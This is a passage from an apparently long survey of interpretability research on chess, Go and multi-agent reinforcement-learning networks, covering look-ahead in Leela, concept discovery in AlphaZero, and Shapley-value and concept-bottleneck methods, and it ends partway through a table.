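A network could play well by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces, without considering any later moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether Leela does consider later moves. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns.

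If Leela looks ahead, activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this by activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, then run the network again and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the saved ones.
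4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

The researchers chose board changes that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's, so the test targeted computations that Leela performs and the weaker network does not.

The researchers measured the fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

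The important information also moved between squares. In early layers the changed square mattered most. The third move's landing square became important in middle layers, and the first move's landing square became important in late layers. One attention head, L12H12, appears to carry information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero.

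Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, so that the network could not compute what the rook would do there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of Leela's top move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

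Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, the probability that the third move lands on square $y$ is

$$\Pr(y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right),$$

where $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations on the two squares, the probe learns $U$, $V$ and $c$, and softmax turns the scores of all squares into probabilities. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Unlike the probe results for OpenAI Five, this one comes with interventions on the same squares, so there is good evidence that the network uses what the probe detects.

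Patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 was the most important head when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed on a different square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. The network therefore seems to handle future moves in several ways rather than by one general procedure. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly,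 the seventh, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

In puzzles with two possible lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. But nobody has yet described the full calculation that produces its move.

### Reading a move from every layer

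Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at an earlier layer. To read a move from layer 8, for example, they set the output of every later layer to zero, kept the later rescaling of the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that calculates the move probabilities. This method, an extension of the "logit lens", adds no trained parts, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzles itself.

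The researchers number the layers from 0 to 14. In a tournament, moves read from layer 5 earned an Elo rating of 993, those from layer 10 earned 1082, and those from layer 13 earned 1670. The full network reached 2268, so most of the improvement comes in the last few layers.

In some puzzles, however, a middle layer gives the correct move the highest probability, but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 46%. In 68% of them, the network chose a quiet move instead.

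A middle layer might have picked the right move by luck. It plays like a weak player, who can solve some puzzles without calculating, just by favouring captures and checks. The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and the probe predicted it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

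So look-ahead still supports the correct move in many forgotten puzzles, but it may not be the main reason a middle layer ranked it first. Sandmann and colleagues also cut the link in puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and layer 13 still ranked the correct move first. The correct move lost first place in only 30% of these puzzles.

### A forgotten checkmate

In one of the forgotten puzzles, Black can force checkmate in two moves by sacrificing the queen with a capture on f1. The table shows the probabilities of this move, another queen capture and two queen retreats.

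| Read from | Capture on f1 (correct) | Capture on h2 | Retreat to c8 | Retreat to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

After layer 0, four queen captures share almost all the probability, so the correct move probably leads at first because it is a capture. In layer 12, the other captures lose most of their probability and the correct move has nearly all of it, which looks more like the result of calculation. Two layers later, a retreat is the most probable move.

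Some of the correct move's remaining probability depends on look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in L12H12, that probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

Leela can also identify the capture as winning when given the resulting position. The same network has a second output that estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. It gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the move, 99.8% after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

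### Steering away from safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They tested this with concepts from Stockfish 8, including king safety and threats, which McGrath and colleagues had used for their probes. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept $c$ on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

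Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ read from that layer, and $\Delta c_m$ is the change in the concept if the player makes the move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 30, the average is 14 − 9 = 5. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

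To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network. Using positions from ordinary games, they found the direction in a layer's activations that most increases a concept's weight in the final choice, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The most effective push reduced the weight of the opponent's threats. It was applied at layer 13, at half the typical size of the activations, and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions worked much less well.

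On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led the network to solve 519 more puzzles and fail 129 that it had previously solved. But with the push, it also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the push does more than restore answers that the last layer suppressed. It may make the network more likely to choose risky moves in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The experiment shows that a preference for safety influences these choices, but not that it is the only cause. Sandmann and colleagues do not describe how the network implements this preference. The clearest evidence of its location is that 63% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before the last feed-forward step.

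### Replacing the layers with sparse features

A direction for "opponent threats" is a broad summary of many calculations. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to break the calculations into smaller parts. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network, and trained a simpler substitute for each of its attention and feed-forward steps. The substitute for a feed-forward step, called a transcoder, works like this:

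$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

The input $x$ is the list of numbers for one square. The transcoder turns it into 16,384 feature activations, sets all but the 30 largest to zero, and uses those 30 to compute $\hat{y}$, an approximation of the original output. Lorsa, the substitute for an attention step, also has 16,384 features, each carrying one kind of information between squares.

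Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary units. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules to check some of their feature descriptions. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. Another was described as marking squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. When the feature was active, this description was right 67% of the time, but the feature was active on only 10% of such squares. It may detect something narrower than its description.

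To explain a move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the resulting map of the calculation a reasoning pathway.

One pathway explains a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook checkmate on h4, the sequence from Jenner and colleagues' example. Features on h4 represent the rook's attack, and later attention features carry this information back to g6. This agrees with the patching results, although the network and method differ.

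The pathways for different candidate moves share few features. On average, the 100 most influential features for the network's first choice and the 100 for its second overlapped by 7%, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. The calculations for different moves therefore run largely in parallel, which leaves open how the network compares them.

In some layers, the substitutes may fail to reproduce up to 40% of the variation in the original output, so a pathway can leave out part of the calculation.

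### A missed checkmate in one

BT4 solves 99.6% of puzzles that require checkmate in one move without search. Lin and colleagues examined a position in which it failed. White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate, because a bishop on d3 protects that square. BT4 assigned this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a higher probability to a pawn capture on g7.

The researchers first confirmed that the network uses the relevant facts. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting these connections lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends. When the researchers copied it to h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

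White's own pawn on g2 unexpectedly contributed to the network's mistake, although it has nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn from the board made the network choose correctly, and so did leaving it there but deleting the feature that detects it.

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Pawn feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
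| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues call this "defensive fixation". They attribute it to the pawn protecting White's queen on h3, which makes the position look secure and immediate action less necessary. Deleting the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, as though the queen had lost its protection.

However, this accounts for only a small part of the effect. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for deleting the pawn feature. A tendency to move an unprotected queen also cannot explain why the queen's capture on d7 became so unlikely. The experiment clearly identifies the pawn as a cause, but most of the path from the pawn to the decision is still unknown.

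### Two accounts of caution

Both studies found networks that passed up a winning attack, and both got the networks to choose it by weakening something related to defence. Sandmann and colleagues have broader evidence, from thousands of puzzles, but their explanation relies on general concepts borrowed from Stockfish. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a particular piece, but only in one position.

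The two cases may not have the same cause. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, the network usually replaces a forcing move with a quiet one. In Lin and colleagues' position, its first choice was a capture with check, which is not a cautious move. The pawn feature is also in layer 0, while the forgetting happens mostly in the last layer. Information about the pawn could still feed into a late preference for safety. Steering BT4 away from safe play in the missed-checkmate position, or tracing sparse features through the forgotten puzzles, could test whether the two cases share a cause.

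### The part played by search

In normal play, Leela's network only guides a tree search. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move $i$ with the highest

$$q_i + c\,p_i\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the move's average value so far, $p_i$ is the network's probability for it, $n_i$ is its number of visits, $n$ is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. A low $p_i$ delays a move but does not rule it out. In the forgotten checkmate, the retreat to c8 has a probability more than six times that of the winning capture, so its second term starts out more than six times as large. Once the search tries the capture and finds checkmate, the capture's average value rises and the search keeps returning to it.

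Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers forgotten puzzles if it can search for long enough. It would need less searching if it used the probabilities from layer 13 instead of those from the last layer. But the last layer makes the search more efficient on puzzles that the network already solves.

To check whether the training method itself teaches caution, they also ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network would have learned from them. On average, 93% of the visits went to the correct move. Training would so have taught the network the solutions if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The most likely explanation is that caution worked well in the positions the network trained on and carried over to unusual ones where it fails.

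### Self-play or chess?

Self-play could have caused that caution. Puzzles on Lichess come from games between people, who often blunder into positions where a sacrifice wins. Strong networks playing each other may rarely allow this, so most sacrifices in the games they learn from would fail. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but all of those networks come from the same self-play project.

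Other findings are probably more specific to chess. *Chessformer* (2026) describes sparse features for two common tactics, forks and pins, in Maia-3, a network built to predict human moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines a network whose playing strength can be set to different Elo ratings. At higher settings, the attention heads that matter for knight forks lie in deeper layers, although the weights stay the same. The depth at which a network handles a tactic can therefore depend on the playing strength it is set to, and not only on how it was trained.

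Look-ahead is harder to attribute to self-play. Leela's network is trained to predict the result of a search, which rewards it for anticipating what the search will find. Training a network to predict the moves of strong human players, or the evaluations of a program like Stockfish, might also reward look-ahead. Researchers could test this by training the same network design once on self-play games and once on human games, then repeating the patching and the layer-by-layer readings on both networks. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues made this comparison.

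## Finding concepts that are new to people and teaching them

McGrath and colleagues could test AlphaZero's network only for concepts that people had already named and written programs to calculate. But AlphaZero learned without human games, so it could also have learned concepts that people had not thought of. Other programs have surprised experts with their play. The poker program Libratus outplayed champions in 2017 with very large "overbets", which, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), were not then part of top-level poker. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators.

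In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's chess network for knowledge that people lack but could learn. A surprising move may not reflect such knowledge, because the program may only have calculated further than people can. They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for concepts that underlie a plan (a sequence of moves) rather than a single position. They published a revised account in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

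### From a preferred line of play to a vector

The method needs no labels, because AlphaZero's tree search supplies the contrast between good and bad plans:

1. Pick positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. These positions probably depend on something the network learned late in training.
2. Run the search from one of these positions. Take the line of play it prefers and a line it examined but rejected, with a lower value or fewer visits. Skip the pair if the two lines scored about the same, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.
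3. Record one layer's activations at each depth $t$, calling them $z_t^+$ for the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for the rejected one.
4. Find the sparsest vector $v$ that scores the preferred line higher at every depth.

Step 4 is an optimisation problem:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^{\top} z_t^+ \ge v^{\top} z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$ pushes most of the vector's entries to zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' probes. As stated, the conditions also allow an all-zero vector, so a working version must require some minimum difference between the two lines.

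Suppose a layer has three activations and the minimum difference is 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1, 0) at the first depth and (2, −1, 1) at the second. The solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, because the first activation is enough to separate the lines at both depths.

Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece. They also add rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one at later moves, which gives the vector more conditions to satisfy. Even so, a layer with 16,384 activations allows so many vectors that one will usually fit a handful of lines by chance. Most of the work is therefore in deciding which vectors to keep.

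### Where to look for unfamiliar concepts

To choose layers, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network and did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. They then compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. A set's rank is the number of independent directions it contains.

| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
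| 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 |
| 23 (move probabilities) | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games cover about 5% more directions than human games at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23, so the search for concepts focused on those layers. The input positions from the two sets of games have similar ranks, which is some evidence that AlphaZero's games do not simply contain more varied positions. But rank is a crude measure, because two sets of positions can have the same rank and still differ in many ways. An extra direction in the activations also may not correspond to a useful idea about chess.

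### Can another network learn it?

A vector that fits one position may not fit any others, so Schut and colleagues looked for more positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the same conditions. They called these positions prototypes and tested whether a weaker network could learn from them.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. The researchers picked the latest version that chose the same move as the final network in less than 20% of the test prototypes, so that the student could play chess but had not yet learned the concept. They trained it to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move on the rest.

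After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, even though those positions also came with the final network's answers. However, the prototypes also improved the students' play in random positions, so part of what the students learned was not specific to the concept.

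This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so it is not an estimate of what share of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

### Is it new to people?

The second filter measures whether AlphaZero's games express a vector better than human games do. From each set of activations, the researchers calculated a list of basis vectors, which are standard directions that can be combined to build others. They then tried to rebuild $v$ from the first $k$ vectors in each list:

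$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The vectors $u_i^h$ come from human games and $u_i^a$ from AlphaZero's. If the best reconstruction from human games leaves an error of 0.30 and the best from AlphaZero's leaves 0.25, the novelty score is 0.05. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the vectors left after the teaching test. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

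A positive score is a modest requirement, because it means only that human games express the vector less well, not that the idea never occurs in them. The comparison may also favour AlphaZero, since the vectors came from positions in its own games. People may also understand a plan but avoid it because it is too risky to carry out under time pressure. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero may differ partly because people play to beat a particular, fallible opponent.

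### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test was on people. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in three phases:

1. They solved puzzles made from the prototypes, without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero's search had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase, and no two players had the same concepts. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles went into the first phase and which into the third. The players received no written explanation and were not told which concept a puzzle belonged to. In every phase, the researchers also asked them to summarise their thinking in their own words.

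In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, to g5. Black advances a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The bishop is now where the grandmaster put it, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at six together. White stands better after this sacrifice only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

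All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's lines:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their comments suggest the ideas were unfamiliar. They called moves "clever", "something new" and "not natural", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

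### Reasons the scores could have risen

Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Almost half of the gain came from the first grandmaster, who had solved none before the lesson.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for these counts and would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. If scores change by whole puzzles, a total gain of 11 with this pattern of rises and falls has a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Among the ten concepts whose scores changed, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which fairly describes its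 size.

Without a control group, even a larger sample would not show what caused the improvement. No players solved both sets of puzzles without a lesson in between, or with a lesson on unrelated positions instead. A player who has just seen a dozen puzzles with strange, quiet solutions may simply start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players of this standard already look for non-obvious ideas and are harder to prime. The student networks did have such a control, and the prototypes helped them even in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters could have benefited in the same general way.

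The players also may not have learned the concepts that the vectors represent. A player can find AlphaZero's move in one puzzle, and even explain it, without seeing what that puzzle shares with others from the same concept. The bishop puzzle, for example, is grouped with one in which White quietly repositions the queen and later sacrifices a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element is not immediately clear. Their best description is that the plans use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the player's own pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Asking the players to sort a mix of puzzles by concept would test their understanding more directly.

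*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study covered only standard chess. The 2025 paper examines a network that plays without search. This network is rated 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. AlphaZero's concepts might likewise depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

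### Learning many plan features at once

Schut and colleagues solve a separate optimisation problem for every vector. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) trained one model to find many features together in Leela Chess Zero. Like Lin and colleagues' transcoders, a sparse autoencoder uses only a few active features at a time, but it learns to rebuild its input activations rather than a layer's output. Poupart's version receives the activations for a starting position joined to those for a later position from either the preferred line or a rejected one.

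It divides the features into common ones, $c$, which should describe the shared starting position, and differentiating ones, $d$, which should describe the plan. An extra penalty enforces the division:

$$\lVert c^+ - c^- \rVert_1 + \lVert d^+ \odot d^- \rVert_1$$

The plus and minus signs again mark the preferred and rejected lines, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term is zero if the common features are the same for both lines. The second is zero if no differentiating feature is active in both. For example, if $d^+ = (2, 0)$, the second term is 0 when $d^- = (0, 3)$ and 2 when $d^- = (1, 3)$.

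The division into differentiating and common features worked poorly. A linear probe for telling preferred lines of play from rejected ones reached an F1 score of 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, although the common ones should have been of little use. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, which contradicts the table of results.) Both scores are low, but what makes one plan good may be irrelevant to another, in which case a single linear probe would struggle even with useful features. Some common features also seemed to have memorised particular lines of play.

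Poupart presents two hand-picked features, one apparently linked to the safety of pieces and the other to threats by rooks. Chess players already know both ideas. Poupart did not filter the features for novelty or try to teach them to anyone, so the study offers a less demanding way to generate candidate concepts but no evidence that any are new.

### What Go players learned from programs

Professional Go players have been learning from programs for years by training with them and studying their moves, without using concept vectors. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies that linked exposure to AI in board games with better and more original moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. They also study whether professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, as strong programs do.

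They measure this with what they call strategic tension. First, the Go program KataGo predicts who will end up owning each point on the board. The researchers then divide the position into groups of connected stones and contested empty zones, add a stone at a random point, and record how the predicted ownership of each group and zone shifts. After repeating this five times, they link groups to one another and to zones with the weight

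$$w(i,j) = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\big|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\big|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}.$$

$\Delta_i$ is the shift in ownership of item $i$, and the bar means an average over the added stones. The weight shrinks with the distance $d_{ij}$, at a rate set by $L_0$, which depends on how much of the board is still open. $E$ gives more weight to groups close to capture when two groups are linked, and to large zones when a group is linked to a zone.

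Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of all these weights, and it grows when many items depend strongly on one another. It is 1 if only two items are linked, with a weight of 1, and 2 if three items are all linked to one another with that weight.

In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Since 2016, professionals have come close to the level of tension in games by Leela Zero, a program that learned by self-play. They do not seem to have copied programs' superficial habits. A mixed group of tournament programs tended to play far from the previous move and avoid contact with enemy stones, but modern professionals do both slightly less than their predecessors did.

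Greater skill alone would not explain the rise in tension, because among players of the same period, tension falls as skill increases. High tension is not in itself a sign of sophistication, since beginners produce a lot of it by fighting everywhere at once, and random moves produce more than professional play does.

The increase began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, which counts against the claim that AI taught people this style. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but these were much weaker than top professionals, who had much less reason to imitate them. Other changes in professional Go may have started the trend, and AlphaGo and its successors may then have accelerated it. The study has no comparison group of professionals who did not train with AI.

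The results also do not establish that people now handle complex positions better, because Cerioli and colleagues did not measure the error rate of earlier professionals. In positions where either side could still win, 4.4% of moves by professionals since 2016 were mistakes that lost at least three points, compared with 2.1% of moves by the tournament programs. The professionals' error rate rose as the game went on. Comparing the two generations of professionals in equally tense positions would show whether players have learned to manage the complexity or only to accept it.

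## Explaining how a team acts together

A chess or Go program chooses all of its side's moves, so a full account of its network would explain them all. In a team, the result also depends on how the members' policies fit together. Suppose one robot holds a door open while another carries a box through. A saliency map for the first robot may highlight the door handle, and a probe may detect its distance from the door, but neither shows that the robot stays at the open door because of the other robot.

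Agents can also look coordinated when each follows its own routine, as in the landmark task, where each agent consistently favoured one landmark.

The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) measures coordination in a chase where the pursuers are slower than their target, which follows a fixed escape rule. Each pursuer learned its own policy, starting with easy chases in which the pursuers were faster. They eventually caught a target moving at twice their speed, while the comparison methods failed when the pursuers had less than 80% of the target's speed. The pursuers could not send messages, but they could see one another's positions. By the thesis's measure of how much one pursuer's position influences its teammates, they exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods. (One bit is the information in the answer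 to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) This kind of measure can overstate coordination, because pursuers reacting to the same target move in related ways even if they ignore each other. Changing or removing an agent tests coordination more directly.

### Dividing the credit

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the reward that a group $S$ earns, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

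$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is what agent $i$ adds to a group. The fraction weights the groups as though the agents joined one at a time in random order, so the Shapley value is the average amount agent $i$ adds when it joins.

Suppose agent A alone earns 2, agent B alone earns 4, and together they earn 10. If A joins first, it adds 2 and B then adds 8. If B joins first, it adds 4 and A then adds 6. The Shapley values are therefore (2 + 6)/2 = 4 for A and (8 + 4)/2 = 6 for B, which add up to the team's 10.

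The two agents earn 4 more together than they do separately, and the method splits this bonus equally. But the Shapley values would also be 4 and 6 if A earned 4 alone, B earned 6 alone and they gained nothing from working together, so the values measure how much each agent contributes but not whether the agents coordinate.

### What it means for an agent to be absent

Calculating $v(A)$ for a trained team requires a game without B, but many games need something to control B's character. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, compared three substitutes for B's actions: no action, random actions, and the actions of a randomly chosen teammate.

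The choice can change the values even though the full team plays exactly as before. The table continues the example, with two possible effects of random actions:

| Absent agents | Nobody present | A present | B present | Both present | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Act at random, each earning 1 by luck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
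| Act at random, each costing the team 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Heuillet and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks in which the agents trained together. In the first, three predators chased a faster prey. The predators learned with MADDPG, an actor-critic method that uses information about all the agents during training, while the prey learned with a single-agent algorithm. Predators that caught the prey more often had higher Shapley values. When they gave the predators different speeds, the fastest had the highest value and the slowest had a value near zero. Catches are an imperfect check, however, because a predator can also contribute by driving the prey towards a teammate.

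The second task, Harvest, was a better test. Six agents, trained with the actor-critic algorithm A3C, gathered apples from trees that stop producing if the agents pick them bare. One agent had a Shapley value close to zero, and recordings showed it wandering without picking anything. When the researchers removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' Shapley values barely changed.

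In Harvest, idle substitutes gave much higher Shapley values than the other two kinds, by an average of 73.1 units of reward. The other two kinds differed from each other by only 20.5. Heuillet and colleagues attribute the lower values to the damage that moving substitutes do, and recommend idle ones. But as the last row of the table shows, a harmful substitute normally makes the agent it replaces look more valuable. The lower values may instead mean that the moving substitutes picked some apples. Idle substitutes also have a drawback, because a motionless teammate may be unlike anything the other agents met in training.

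An exact calculation needs the reward of every possible group. There are 8 groups for three agents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty, and each must play many games because results vary. The researchers therefore also estimated the values from randomly chosen groups, playing each group with and without the agent in question. With this method, the number of games grows only in proportion to the number of agents, but 1,000 comparisons per agent still took about ten hours for five Harvest agents on a desktop processor. When the predators were equally fast, the estimates differed from the exact values by 5% on average. The values are averages over many games, so they cannot explain a particular action or a single defeat.

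### Policies that pass through named concepts

Shapley values don't show whether agents have learned to coordinate or have found some other way to earn the reward. To address this question, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built agents with a concept bottleneck. The network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as a teammate's position, and then chooses its action based on those estimates. Researchers can overwrite an estimate during a game and see what happens.

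Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. If they deliver fewer soups when one cook is given false estimates of the other's position, that cook's policy depends on where its teammate is. If scrambling all of a cook's estimates doesn't change the score, that cook was probably contributing nothing.

The project's code, *concept marl*, trains the agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. It covers a cooking game, Capture the Flag, and Clean Up, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Grupen and colleagues report that their interventions reliably detected coordination, including in environments that did not require it. They also found evidence that the method can identify "lazy" agents, and the policies performed as well as ordinary ones. Dependence on a teammate's position does not always indicate teamwork, though, because an agent may use that information only to avoid collisions.

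In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested a similar design with robots playing a form of tag, in which attackers try to reach a goal before defenders tag them. The defenders shared one policy and trained with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. The attackers followed hand-written strategies, so this was not self-play.

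Each defender estimated where the attackers were, which way they lay, whether one was within tagging range, which one to pursue, and whether the attackers were coming from the left, from the right or moving at random. During training, a program supplied the correct answers, and the network lost reward for wrong estimates. The table shows how often the defenders won:

| Game | Ordinary policy | Concept policy | Concept policy with corrected estimates |
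|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two against two | 19% | 83% | 84% |
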